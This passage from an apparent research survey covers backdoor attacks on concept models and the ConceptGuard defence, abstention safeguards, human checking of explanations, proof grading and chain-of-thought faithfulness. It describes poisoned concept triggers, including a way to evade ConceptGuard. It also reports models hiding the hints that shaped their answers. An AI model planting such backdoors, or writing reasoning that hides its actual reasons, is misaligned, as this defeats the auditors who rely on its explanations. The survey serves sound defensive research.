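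People had trouble spotting the trigger. Three computer vision experts looked at the concept values of 30 poisoned and 30 clean examples. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of poisoned examples they found with the share of flagged examples that were poisoned, were 0.67, 0.34 and 0.06. Calling every example poisoned would also score 0.67, so the best expert did no better than that.

An automatic check against an ontology might do better, because 20 altered values would probably conflict with the target class's row. A decoder that follows a written table also has no learned final stage in which to hide the backdoor. Poisoned concept labels could still corrupt the part readers, and no published test of CAT has included either idea.

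### Splitting the concepts into groups

In *Guarding the Gate*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2024) propose a defence called ConceptGuard. It groups the concepts by meaning, trains a separate classifier on each group and takes a majority vote. Each classifier receives only a piece of the trigger, which makes the backdoor harder to learn.

The table shows how often the attack succeeded with 5% of the training data poisoned. ConceptGuard used four groups for the birds and six for the animals.

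| Attack | Birds, no defence | Birds, ConceptGuard | Animals, no defence | Animals, ConceptGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT | 44.7% | 11.6% | 48.2% | 13.7% |
| CAT+ | 89.7% | 17.2% | 63.8% | 9.2% |

ConceptGuard also restored accuracy on clean animal pictures to about the level of an unattacked model. For birds, accuracy stayed near 78.7%, about three points below an unattacked model, so the defence mostly disabled the trigger without undoing the poisoning's other effects.

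The protection depends heavily on the number of groups. On the animals, CAT+ succeeded for 5.4% of pictures with four groups, 67.5% with five and 9.2% with six. Using five groups was slightly worse than using no defence. A defender who doesn't know the trigger has no obvious way to tell in advance which number will fail. With 10% of the bird data poisoned, CAT+ still succeeded for 34% of pictures, down from 92%.

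Lai and colleagues also prove that a small enough trigger cannot change the vote. If the winning class has N₁ votes and the runner-up has N₂, the guarantee covers triggers of up to

(N₁ − N₂) / 2

concepts, or slightly fewer when the rule for breaking ties favours the runner-up. Each altered concept can corrupt at most one group, which may take a vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up. With four groups in full agreement, the guarantee covers at most two concepts, and with six groups it covers at most three. The triggers in the tests had 20 and 17 concepts, enough to reach every group, so the proof doesn't explain the protection in the table. The tests also used the original attacks, which took no account of the groups. An attacker who knew about ConceptGuard could try to plant a complete smaller trigger in each group.

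## Refusing to answer: error rates, coverage and human checkers

When a system abstains, somebody else has to do the work. Rejecting answers is therefore worthwhile only if it catches errors that a simpler rule would miss, or if it makes the remaining work easier. The simplest such rule is to abstain whenever an ordinary classifier's confidence is low. That rule can fail badly on unfamiliar combinations of parts. Ngo and colleagues found a model that was wrong on all of its most confident answers in that setting, but most tasks are less extreme.

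### Asking an expert about one concept

Joren and colleagues designed conceptual safeguards to reduce the work left for people. Their example is a photograph of a skin lesion that may be a melanoma. When the system is too uncertain to answer, it asks a dermatologist about one or two features of the lesion instead of handing over the whole diagnosis. It works in five steps:

1. A detector estimates the probability that each concept, such as irregular blood vessels, is present.
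2. A second model, trained on true concept values, gives the chance of melanoma for every possible combination of concepts.
3. The safeguard averages these chances, weighting each combination by its probability.
4. It answers only if the result is above 1 − τ or below τ, where τ is a small number such as 0.1. Otherwise it abstains.
5. An expert can then confirm whether selected concepts are present. Their probabilities become 1 or 0, and the safeguard repeats the calculation.

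Suppose there are only two concepts, with a 70% chance that the lesion is dotted and a 60% chance that it has irregular vessels. The chances of melanoma in this example are invented.

| Dotted | Irregular vessels | Probability of combination | Chance of melanoma | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.42 | 0.95 | 0.399 |
| Yes | No | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.168 |
| No | Yes | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.126 |
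| No | No | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.012 |

The products add up to 0.705, so with τ = 0.1 the safeguard abstains. A model that first rounded both concepts to "present" would assign melanoma a probability of 95% and would answer.

To choose which concept to ask about, the safeguard calculates

q(1 − q)(f₁ − f₀)²

where q is the probability that the concept is present, and f₁ and f₀ are the chances of melanoma if the expert says yes or no. This gives 0.043 for the vessels and 0.026 for the dots, so it asks about the vessels first. A yes raises the chance of melanoma to 0.875, which is still too low. A second yes, for the dots, raises it to 0.95.

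Multiplying the concept probabilities assumes that the detector's uncertainties are independent, but they aren't if the detector infers the dots from the vessels. The safeguard is also looser than a strict evidence check, because it responds to uncertainty about the evidence and doesn't require any particular concept.

### What the safeguard gains over plain confidence

Joren and colleagues compared the safeguard with an ordinary network that predicts the answer directly and abstains when its confidence is low. The table shows coverage when each system had to be at least 90% confident. In the last column, the system could ask for confirmations within a budget of 20%.

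| Task | Ordinary network | Concept model without averaging | Safeguard alone | Safeguard with confirmations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 0% | 0% | 14.3% | 72.9% |
| Skin cancer | 0% | 0% | 36.6% | 39.0% |
| Warblers | 100% | 74.0% | 87.3% | 100% |
| Flycatchers | 82.7% | 44.2% | 36.5% | 100% |

Without an expert, the safeguard beat plain confidence on the two skin tasks and lost on the two bird tasks. The skin cancer result also depends on the cut-off. At 80% confidence, the ordinary network answered 86.6% of cases, while the safeguard answered 36.6% without confirmations and 85.4% with them. Joren and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary network may be better when the concepts leave out much of the relevant information.

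These figures measure how often a system was confident, not how often it was right. Answers above a 90% cut-off are at least 90% accurate only if the system is calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 90% probability happen 90% of the time. In the paper's plots of measured accuracy against coverage, the safeguard generally does better than the concept model without averaging. But the melanoma percentages are consistent with a test set of just 70 pictures, in which case 14.3% is ten pictures.

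Most of the gain came from the confirmations, and choosing the right concepts helped. For flycatchers at a 95% cut-off, the safeguard's coverage was 63.5% with randomly chosen concepts and 84.6% with concepts chosen by the formula. However, the researchers used the true labels in place of a real expert, so the confirmations were never wrong.

More confirmations can also reduce coverage. For melanoma at an 85% cut-off, the safeguard answered every case with a confirmation budget of 20%, but only 88.6% of them with a budget of 50%. Joren and colleagues write that confirmation should in principle always improve coverage, but a confirmed concept can contradict the others and lower the system's confidence, in which case abstaining is the right response.

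Coverage also doesn't include the expert's time. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a benchmark for concept models, therefore takes the coverage and subtracts the average share of concepts that people have to check. In its opening example, checking uncertain concepts raises coverage from 20% to 40% at the same target accuracy. By this measure, the checking saves work only if people check fewer than 20% of the concepts per case on average.

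### Scoring an image crop as evidence

A fixed list of concepts isn't practical for a model that answers arbitrary questions about pictures. *SIEVES* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) instead requires a vision-language model to supply its own evidence, which is the image crops it zoomed in on before answering. A smaller model, the selector, separately scores whether the answer seems correct, whether the crops show the relevant part of the picture, and whether they support the answer. The system abstains if the weighted sum of these scores is too low. In one test, it abstained when the question was about something in the foreground but the crop showed a can in the background.

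Rodriguez and Rohrbach trained the selector on answers from one openly available model, Pixel-Reasoner, to questions about detailed photographs and financial documents. For the second score, a set of crops counted as good if it covered at least 75% of the marked regions on average. For the third, another vision-language model judged whether the crops supported the answer, and its labels matched human labels in 92% of 200 samples.

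They then tested the selector, without retraining it, on five unfamiliar sets of questions and on answers from two stronger models, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Each cell in the table gives the highest coverage within the allowed error rate, first for a selector trained only to predict whether the answer is correct, then for SIEVES. Both selectors received the crops.

| Questions (allowed error rate) | Pixel-Reasoner | o3 | Gemini 3 Pro |
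|---|---|---|---|
| V* Bench, detailed photographs (5%) | 1.4% / 9.7% | 0.0% / 23.1% | 40.7% / 95.0% |
| HR-Bench, detailed photographs (1%) | 0.0% / 2.3% | 1.0% / 8.0% | 4.5% / 14.4% |
| MME-RealWorld, including diagrams and tables (5%) | 0.0% / 4.0% | 0.1% / 1.7% | 1.2% / 12.2% |
| VizWiz, from blind users (20%) | 0.1% / 7.6% | 0.0% / 11.7% | 0.0% / 8.1% |
| AdVQA, written to fool models (10%) | 0.2% / 2.8% | 3.8% / 8.2% | 32.5% / 33.3% |

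SIEVES did better in every cell, so the training transferred to new tasks and models. But in most cells it abstained on more than 85% of questions. The 95% for Gemini 3 Pro is less impressive because that model was right 94.3% of the time and could meet the 5% limit by abstaining on very few questions. Averaged over seven error rates from 1% to 30%, SIEVES increased coverage for o3 and Gemini 3 Pro by 0.7 to 9.8 points, depending on the questions.

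SIEVES also beat abstaining when the model's own confidence was low, at least for Pixel-Reasoner, whose internal probabilities are available. On V* Bench, SIEVES had an average coverage of 59.5%, compared with 50.2% for the confidence method. On the last three sets in the table, the confidence method never averaged more than 0.7% coverage, while SIEVES averaged 6.6% to 18.7%. This comparison isn't possible for o3 and Gemini 3 Pro because their providers don't release these probabilities.

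Another simple alternative to SIEVES is to ask the model the same question five times and abstain when the answers disagree. This takes about five times as much computation as SIEVES. Its average coverage was slightly higher than that of SIEVES on the two sets of detailed photographs, but much lower on MME-RealWorld (4.0% against 18.1%). Using the SIEVES scores to weight the five answers worked better than either method alone.

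### How much the evidence scores contribute

The score for whether the crops support the answer is the closest of the three to an evidence check, but it added almost nothing. For Pixel-Reasoner, average coverage on the unfamiliar questions was 24.1% with the correctness score alone and 27.0% when a score for the crops' location was added. Adding the support score as well left coverage at 27.0%. A selector that used only the location score reached 17.3%, so the evidence scores can't replace the correctness score.

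On questions similar to the training data, the evidence scores gave no benefit (26.6% against 26.7%). Ngo and colleagues similarly found that, with birds, the evidence check helped with new classes but not with familiar ones.

All these coverage figures use the best cut-off for each set of questions, which can't be known without the right answers. Rodriguez and Rohrbach also tested a cut-off fixed in advance, using separate questions from one of the training sources. Each correct answer from o3 earned one point, each wrong answer lost two and each abstention scored zero. SIEVES averaged 12.2 points per 100 questions, and the correctness-only selector averaged 6.6.

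SIEVES doesn't compare its selective answering with answering every question, which sometimes scores higher. On HR-Bench, o3 was right 82% of the time, so answering everything would score 82 − 2 × 18 = 46 points, while SIEVES scored 17.9. On MME-RealWorld, answering everything would lose about 24 points, whereas SIEVES gained 7.0. The fixed cut-off was far too cautious for the easier questions but prevented large losses on the harder ones.

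Nobody trained the answering models to score well with the selector. If a developer did, the models might learn to supply crops that look convincing whether or not the answer depends on them, as the helpful prover can when it has no hostile opponent.

### Can people spot the wrong answers?

If a system shows its evidence to a person, that person has to be able to tell good evidence from bad. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people can, with 950 online participants, 50 in each of 19 studies. It used four kinds of explanation. Two are heatmaps that highlight influential regions of the picture, and two match regions of the picture to prototypes, which are stored pieces of training images.

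In one task, participants saw an explanation for a single prediction about a bird and judged whether the prediction was right. They accepted 66–76% of the correct predictions, but also 54–67% of the wrong ones. With correct and wrong predictions weighted equally, their judgements were right 52–60% of the time, depending on the explanation, compared with 50% for guessing.

In another task, participants saw explanations for four possible species and chose the one they thought was correct. They chose correctly 34–71% of the time when the model was right. When it was wrong, participants shown the two heatmap methods chose correctly 26% and 32% of the time, close to the 25% expected by chance. People's judgments of which parts looked alike also differed from the models' similarity scores. For one prototype method, the correlation between the two was only 0.06.

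Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations encourage trust even in wrong predictions. Their results fit this, but the study had no group without explanations, so it can't show that the explanations caused the trust. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) also objects that the study hid the strength of each match and sorted the prototypes by class, which isn't how these models work. Kim and colleagues had simplified the displays because the full explanations overwhelmed people in pilot tests.

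Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, included the missing comparison between human checkers and an automatic rule that accepted every label above a confidence cut-off. They asked 320 people without special expertise to accept or reject a classifier's label. Everyone saw the picture, the label and the classifier's confidence, and some also saw a heatmap or the three most similar training pictures with the same label.

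On photographs of everyday objects and animals, the automatic rule made the right decision 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the confidence score were right 84.8% of the time, and those who also had a heatmap up to 88.8%. On dog breeds, which most people know less about, the rule was right 81.1% of the time, and people with confidence scores or heatmaps did worse. The only people who did better than the rule were those shown similar training pictures (82.9%).

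When the researchers altered dog pictures to fool the classifier, people who saw any explanation were more likely to accept the wrong label than people who saw only the confidence score. In a small test with 11 machine-learning researchers, similar pictures again helped more than heatmaps, with average accuracies of 76.7% and 68.0%.

### Explanations that match the model

These results may have been poor because the explanations misrepresented the models. *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) presents a classifier built to avoid this. It processes each part of the picture separately, then adds up the evidence from individual parts and pairs of parts, so the displayed contributions sum exactly to the class score. The rank correlation between a part's claimed contribution and the effect of removing it was 0.94, compared with at most 0.34 for earlier part-based models.

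Thirty-three people tested the explanations, each judging bird pictures with this model and three others. When choosing the true species from four explanations, they were right 43.4% of the time with the new model, 40.4% with a standard heatmap, and 39.4% and 25.3% with two other part-based models. Only the new model's lead over the last of these was statistically significant, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons.

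Participants were better at judging whether a prediction was right when they used the heatmap. Their balanced accuracy, which weights right and wrong predictions equally, was 64.6% with the heatmap and 53.4% with the new model. They rejected 57.1% of wrong predictions with the heatmap and 40.8% with the new model. The study is too small to rank the methods reliably, but it provides no evidence that more faithful explanations help people catch errors. Such explanations can help only if people can tell when the model's reasons are bad.

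None of these studies gave participants a list of parts to look for. Participants had to judge whether an explanation seemed convincing, often for a species they didn't know. Narrower questions are much easier, and people almost never overlooked a missing part in Luo and colleagues' edited photographs. Asking a person "Is there a red breast?" may therefore work much better than asking whether the model's explanation makes sense.

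### Do people correct the concepts?

Conceptual safeguards depend on such narrow questions. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) studied how people handle them in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* However, their participants had to decide for themselves which concepts to correct. In one study, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people distinguished two species of sparrow. Each person judged ten items, eight of which the model classified correctly. Those who had help from the model saw either its answer alone, its answer with six concepts, or its answer with six concepts they could change.

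| Help from the model | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

Showing people the concepts raised their accuracy by only two to four percentage points over showing the answer alone, and none of these overall differences was statistically significant. One encouraging result for error checking was that, when the model misclassified an email, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the answer.

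Participants changed 22% of the wrong concepts in emails and 33% in sparrow pictures. They also changed 9% and 5% of the correct concepts, respectively. About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. Among those who did, accuracy on sparrows was 86%, significantly better than with the answer alone, though these people may have been more motivated.

These rates are far from those of the perfect expert that Joren and colleagues simulated. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because people using a conceptual safeguard check a specific concept, which they are less likely to overlook. But the sparrow study was easier than normal use in one respect, since Bogani and colleagues chose pictures in which all six concepts were clearly visible.

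Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) came closer to clinical use in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*. They asked 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology to tell melanomas from a harmless kind of growth in ten photographs each. The model was right for seven of the ten photographs. Participants could adjust the model's concepts with sliders. The seven who did averaged 78.6% accuracy, compared with 78.0% for those who didn't. With so few participants, the study could have missed a useful benefit. It also used existing photographs, so no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

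Adjusting the concepts seemed to make people trust the model less. They agreed with its original answer on 65.6% of the pictures where they made adjustments and 81.8% of the others, though they may have adjusted the concepts because they already doubted the answer. The adjustments generally left the concept values at least as accurate as before, but mostly didn't improve the model's diagnosis. Furby and colleagues suggest that the model weighted the concepts differently than the doctors did, so the diagnosis might hardly change when a doctor corrected a feature that seemed important.

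## Tests on written answers and step-by-step reasoning

The expected evidence for a written answer depends on what the answer contains. For a factual claim, it is a source passage that settles the claim. For a step in an argument, it is the premises from which the step follows. For a proof, it is every step needed to reach the conclusion.

Missing evidence is easier to confirm in text than in a photograph. A leaf may hide a bird's beak in a photograph, but a premise that isn't on the page is definitely missing from the text. However, a human or machine reader may fill in the premise without noticing. The evidence is also harder to list in advance for text, because many valid arguments can support the same true conclusion.

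### Deleting part of the evidence

The most direct test starts with a claim and enough evidence to settle it, deletes an important part of the evidence, and measures whether the model reports that the rest is insufficient. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) ran an early version in *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, using three small language models trained to check claims against Wikipedia. One claim was that Arthur Jeffrey Dempster discovered uranium-235 in 2005, while the evidence gave the year as 1935. Deleting "in 1935" would leave a grammatical sentence that no longer refutes the claim.

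The researchers deleted whole sentences and optional phrases, then asked people whether the remaining text was still enough evidence. The models were best at detecting missing dates (63% accuracy) and worst at detecting missing adverbs (21%). Extra training on evidence with deletions improved their detection of insufficient evidence by up to 17.8 F1 points, but improved fact-checking by at most 2.6.

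Those models are now very old, but later systems had the same problem. According to *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), no system in the second AVeriTeC shared task, a fact-checking competition, scored above 0.1 on claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence.

Results also depend on how researchers create the insufficient cases, as *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) argues. If they always supply an unrelated passage, a model could succeed just by checking whether the passage is on topic. A passage about Dempster's discovery with the year removed is a better test.

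### Answering from retrieved passages

Many systems search for documents and give them to a language model along with the user's question. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied whether models abstain when those documents don't contain the answer. They call the context sufficient if it supports a definite, plausible answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to determine Ali's country, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. The definition doesn't require the documents to be true, so the context can be sufficient for a wrong answer.

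The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label large numbers of cases. Its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. In one standard question set, 55.4% of the questions had insufficient context.

Adding documents made the models abstain less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some decrease is desirable, since the documents often contain the answer. But the models also gave many wrong answers when the context was insufficient, instead of abstaining.

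Models also gave correct answers to 35–62% of the questions with insufficient context. Some of these answers came from training, and others had a good chance of being guessed correctly, as with yes-or-no questions. Joren and colleagues therefore advise against having models abstain whenever the context is insufficient, because this would discard many correct answers. That makes sense if the aim is accuracy. But just as a classifier shouldn't get credit for recognising a gull by the sky, these correct answers should fail the check if every answer has to rest on the supplied documents.

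Their compromise combines the sufficiency label with the model's confidence to predict whether an answer is wrong. On one set of questions, when Gemma 27B answered only those it was least likely to get wrong according to this prediction, its accuracy was more than 10% higher than with confidence alone. On another set, adding the label gave no improvement.

### A true argument with a missing premise

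A correct final answer is weak evidence that the reasoning is sound. In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025), accuracy fell by up to 65.5% when judges checked the steps as well as the answer. Checking whether each step is true isn't enough either, as this invented example shows:

1. An office network has six computers.
2. It has five cables, each joining two computers.
3. A connected network with n computers and n − 1 cables has no loops.
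4. Therefore, the office network has no loops.

Suppose the office network is connected, meaning that its cables provide a route from any computer to any other. All four statements are then true, but the argument is incomplete because it lacks the premise that the network is connected. Six computers and five cables could also form a triangle of three computers and a separate line of three, and that network has a loop. To find the gap, a checker has to test whether step 4 follows from the earlier steps.

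Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, link each step to the premises it needs. Let F(s | P) be 1 if a checker can verify step s from the set of earlier steps P, and 0 if it can't. P is the premise set for s if

F(s | P) = 1, and F(s | P without p) = 0 for every p in P.

The premises must therefore be enough, and none can be unnecessary. No set of earlier steps is enough for step 4 of the network argument.

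The method first has a language model list the premises for each step. The model then checks the step's arithmetic in isolation and its logic using only those premises. Finally, a program follows the links between steps and their premises to find accumulation errors, which are steps that would be valid if they didn't depend on an earlier mistake.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested this on solutions to maths word problems. The table shows how often two models correctly labelled steps in solutions that reached a wrong answer to a school-level problem.

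| Model and method | Correct steps | Steps with their own error | Accumulation errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, whole solution so far | 96.8% | 60.9% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, linked premises | 88.8% | 75.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o, whole solution so far | 95.8% | 48.2% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4o, linked premises | 94.2% | 55.1% | 44.9% |

The links helped most with accumulation errors, for which a program does the final stage. They also caused some false alarms. On fully correct solutions to harder competition problems, Llama's accuracy fell from 96.2% to 77.9%. A much smaller Llama model did worse overall on those problems with the links than without them.

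Errors that researchers insert can be a poor substitute for real ones. When each step was linked to its premises, GPT-4o labelled 86.7% of steps correctly in school-level solutions with inserted errors, but only 65.2% in solutions with naturally occurring errors. The reference labels came from another model, o1-preview, and the researchers disagreed with its error labels in 5 of the 71 samples they checked.

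The method's error labels cover wrong calculations, logical inconsistencies and accumulation errors, so these results don't show how well it finds missing premises. Step 4 of the network argument doesn't contradict anything, so a model that looks only for inconsistencies could accept it.

### Judges that fill in the gap

A good reasoner can often fill in steps missing from an argument. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) removed steps from reasoning that models had to continue, and accuracy fell by only about 2% on average. Larger models usually reconstructed the missing steps. This helps when solving a problem, but a model that does the same when judging an argument may overlook the gap it was meant to find.

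Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, deleted a required step from worked solutions and asked four models whether the answer followed. The models accepted 78–99% of the incomplete solutions. They rarely rejected intact ones, but one model answered "valid" almost every time, so its low false-alarm rate is little evidence that it can recognize a valid solution. The largest model rejected 29.3% of solutions with an invented fact but only 4.7% of those with a deleted step.

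The question was somewhat ambiguous, because an answer can follow even if the solution omits a step that any reader could reconstruct. Accepting these solutions therefore wasn't always a mistake. The models were also fairly small, with at most 26 billion parameters.

Another of Madiraju's experiments added an unsupported premise to the question. One problem gave no prices, but its question asked for a total in dollars. A model replied that it had no financial information when the added premise was that Jones was born in Ohio, but it calculated $42 when the premise was that Jones sold each item for $3. Across four models, the share of replies that called the question unanswerable fell by 8 to 30 percentage points with useful premises like the price.

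Accepting a price from the person asking can be reasonable, and nobody had told the models to use only the original problem. Accepting a premise is riskier when it comes from a search result or another AI system. In the network argument, someone could supply the missing premise by adding "given that the network is connected", even if it isn't.

### Grading proofs

Longer proofs have more places for a gap. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and inserted flaws, such as an unjustified use of a lemma. They intended each flaw to lower the score by a certain number of points out of seven. Experts then graded the 48 resulting solutions.

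The researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and large disagreements count more than small ones. Agreement between two experts was 0.76. Ordinary model graders stayed below 0.70 even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and no model scored above 0.53 without them. Without a reference, a model has to work out what the proof needs before it can tell what is missing. The sample is small, and newer models may do better.

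In a larger study, *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts graded more than 1,300 university-level proofs. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 4.5 scored proofs up to 0.18 too high on average, and Llama 4 Maverick up to 0.36. Llama passed 90.2% of proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%.

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports that its automatic grader sometimes gave high scores to proofs that had all the expected sections but a false central claim. The grader also treated some fatal errors as minor omissions.

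People also disagree about which omissions matter. Under the grading rules in *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a proof may skip a step that takes little work, but it fails if it calls a step trivial when it isn't obvious. The instructions for a judge in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) are more lenient, and the judge may not report a step as an error merely because it lacks intermediate justification. A proof could therefore pass one check and fail the other without either judge making a mistake. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) avoids some of this confusion by scoring completeness separately from correctness.

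### Many valid routes

The table of bird parts has one row per class, but a conclusion may need several alternative rows. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicGraph*, give the example of Emma, who can enter a vault with a PIN, a fingerprint or a security escort. Seven numbered premises support these routes:

- The PIN route needs premises 1, 4 and 6.
- The fingerprint route needs premises 2, 5 and 6.
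- The escort route needs premises 3 and 7.

Each of these is a minimal support set, meaning it proves the conclusion but would fail to if any premise were removed. An argument that states premises 1, 2, 4 and 5 contains more than half of the list but no complete set, while premises 3 and 7 alone are enough. The overlap score from the bicycle example would wrongly rank the first argument above the second. A sound check has to accept any complete set and give no credit for parts of several sets.

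Listing every set is hard. Wu and colleagues generated 900 logic problems with 2 to 19 valid routes each and asked models to find as many as they could. Gemini 3 Pro found at least one route for 96.1% of the problems, but only 59.6% of all the routes. If a developer used that model to write the list of acceptable arguments, the check would probably reject many valid arguments.

The network argument has the same problem. Requiring every proof to mention connectedness would catch the gap in the original argument, but it could also reject a valid proof that doesn't need the network to be connected. That proof shows there are no loops by repeatedly removing any computer with only one cable until no cables are left.

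Graders can accept proofs that differ from the reference solution. Gonzalez and colleagues told their experts to give such proofs full credit if they were logically complete. A grading prompt in *QED-Nano* (2026) describes the reference as "an anchor for sufficiency, not exclusivity". *RefGrader* (2025) found that grading in several steps with a set of reference solutions worked substantially better than grading in a single step without references.

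A judge can also require evidence that the argument doesn't need. In an example from *LemmaBench* (2026), GPT-5 rejected a proof because of one unjustified clause, even though it found that the main argument was correct and never used the clause. Two other models accepted the proof. A check based on minimal support would ignore the clause, since the proof works without it.

Checking whether the stated premises imply the conclusion is often better than comparing an argument with a list. Wu and colleagues used a language model to translate each step of a proof into formal logic and a program called Prover9 to check it. This method agreed with experts on the validity of about 95% of proofs without using reference solutions. Three language models that judged the proofs directly, with reference solutions, agreed with the experts on 71–84%. The problems came from formal logic, so they were probably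 easier to translate than ordinary writing.

### Proof checkers as the limiting case

Proof assistants such as Lean take this approach furthest. The user writes both the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program checks every inference. To apply the rule about connected networks, the user would have to prove that the office network is connected. Until then, Lean would list this as an unproved goal and reject the theorem.

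Proofs often fail because steps are missing, even when every step given is valid. *VERITAS* (2026) examined 69 theorems for which Claude Haiku 5.5's initial proofs had failed. For 41 of them, the proof checker Lean accepted every step of at least one attempt, but the attempt still left goals unproved.

Written proofs leave a lot unstated. In *ProofGap*, Xie, Hui and colleagues (2026) split textbook solutions to 3,015 calculus and analysis exercises into 26,116 separate statements to prove, nearly nine per exercise. Many depend on conditions that the prose can easily omit, such as that a denominator is not zero or that a series converges.

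A proof attempt can fail even when the statement is true and no premise is missing, just as a part detector can miss a visible beak. In one version of the benchmark, an automatic solver and an AI agent together proved only 29.6% of the statements, although the researchers had Lean proofs for translated versions of all of them. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026) therefore uses separate labels for steps that fail their check, steps whose check is inconclusive, and proofs that leave a required premise unjustified.

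A complete formal proof may still prove the wrong statement. Lean checks the proof against the formal statement, but *Magenta* (2026) points out that this doesn't show that the statement matches the original problem. For example, the person translating a problem might assume that a network is connected when the original doesn't say so. Lean would then accept a proof that solves only this easier problem.

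Such mistakes occur in practice. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes formal statements with missing assumptions or the wrong domain. *Lean-GAP* (2026) gives the example of a flipped quantifier, which could turn "for every" into "there is". In its tests, the model whose statements most often passed all the automatic checks also produced unfaithful translations more often than GPT-5. Another language model judged the translations, so the guarantee of the whole process still depends partly on that model's fallible judgment.

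### Did the model use the reasons it wrote?

Lean can verify that an argument is valid, but not that a model used that argument to reach its answer. Research on faithfulness studies whether it did. In a typical experiment, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that the user favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint influenced it, and faithful reasoning would mention the hint. If the model gives only a plausible argument for C, it has left out a reason for its answer, even if every sentence it wrote is true.

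Models often don't acknowledge the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an earlier study in which DeepSeek R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time. Its own results varied widely between model families, but in every family, models were less likely to acknowledge hints that applied social pressure than hints that involved breaking a rule. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that faithfulness also depends on where and how the hint appears.

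Many models write out their thinking before a separate final answer. *Lie to Me* found that the thinking often mentioned a hint that the final answer omitted, and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) studies the same gap in models with publicly available weights. An auditor who reads only the final answer would miss some of the evidence. Training a model to pass any such check could teach it to write reasoning that looks right but that it doesn't rely on. Prover-verifier games try to reduce this risk by including a hostile prover.

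The hint test can show that a model's account of its reasoning is incomplete, but an account that mentions the hint may still be inaccurate elsewhere. Other tests edit the written reasoning and check whether the answer changes, much as covering a bird's tail in a photo tests whether an image classifier relies on it.

### Detectors that change their verdict

Researchers have also built detectors that estimate whether a piece of reasoning is faithful. *SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these detectors are reliable. Rewording the reasoning shouldn't change a detector's verdict if the answer still depends on the reasoning to the same extent. The researchers applied ten kinds of change, including paraphrasing, reordering steps and translation, to 14,996 reasoning traces from eight model families. Some changes were meant to preserve faithfulness and others to reverse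 it.

When a change preserves faithfulness, the rate of inconsistent verdicts is the probability that a detector's verdict flips. This rate can be high even if the detector is accurate overall. For example, suppose its scores follow a bell curve centred on the cut-off, and rewording randomly raises or lowers each score by half a standard deviation. About 38% of scores are within half a standard deviation of the cut-off, and half of those move towards it, so about 19% of verdicts flip.

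After subtracting the variation between random seeds, Mohammad and colleagues found that rewording and the other changes accounted for only 5.0 percentage points of verdict flips for one existing detector and 7.4 for SIFT, their own. They had predicted that the changes would flip verdicts more than 25% of the time. More than 80% of the inconsistency came from the random seeds, so a detector could reverse its verdict without any rewording.

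Detectors still did much worse after larger changes. When the language changed, one detector's score fell from 0.77 to 0.48, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores also dropped when researchers moved a detector from one family of models to another.

SIFT uses a model's internal activity as well as its output, and abstains when a trace is too unlike its training data. It gave 64% fewer inconsistent verdicts than the best existing detector run with a single seed, but most of its advantage disappeared when the researchers combined four runs of an existing detector. SIFT scored 0.72 and the combined runs scored 0.71 on a measure of consistency, sensitivity to real changes and coverage. When both methods answered for 70% of traces, the difference was not statistically significant.

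SIFT had to abstain on 51% of traces to meet its target error rate, which left coverage at 0.49. The combined score cannot exceed coverage, so the 0.72 must come from a more permissive setting without the same guarantee.

Running a test more times can reduce random variation, but it can't supply information the test doesn't collect. Mohammad and colleagues prove that if two models respond identically to every edit a detector uses, the detector must give both the same verdict, even if only one used its written reasoning. Telling them apart would require different edits or access to the models' internal activity. The proof is simple and applies equally to tests that cover parts of a photograph.

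## Tests on agents that report finished work

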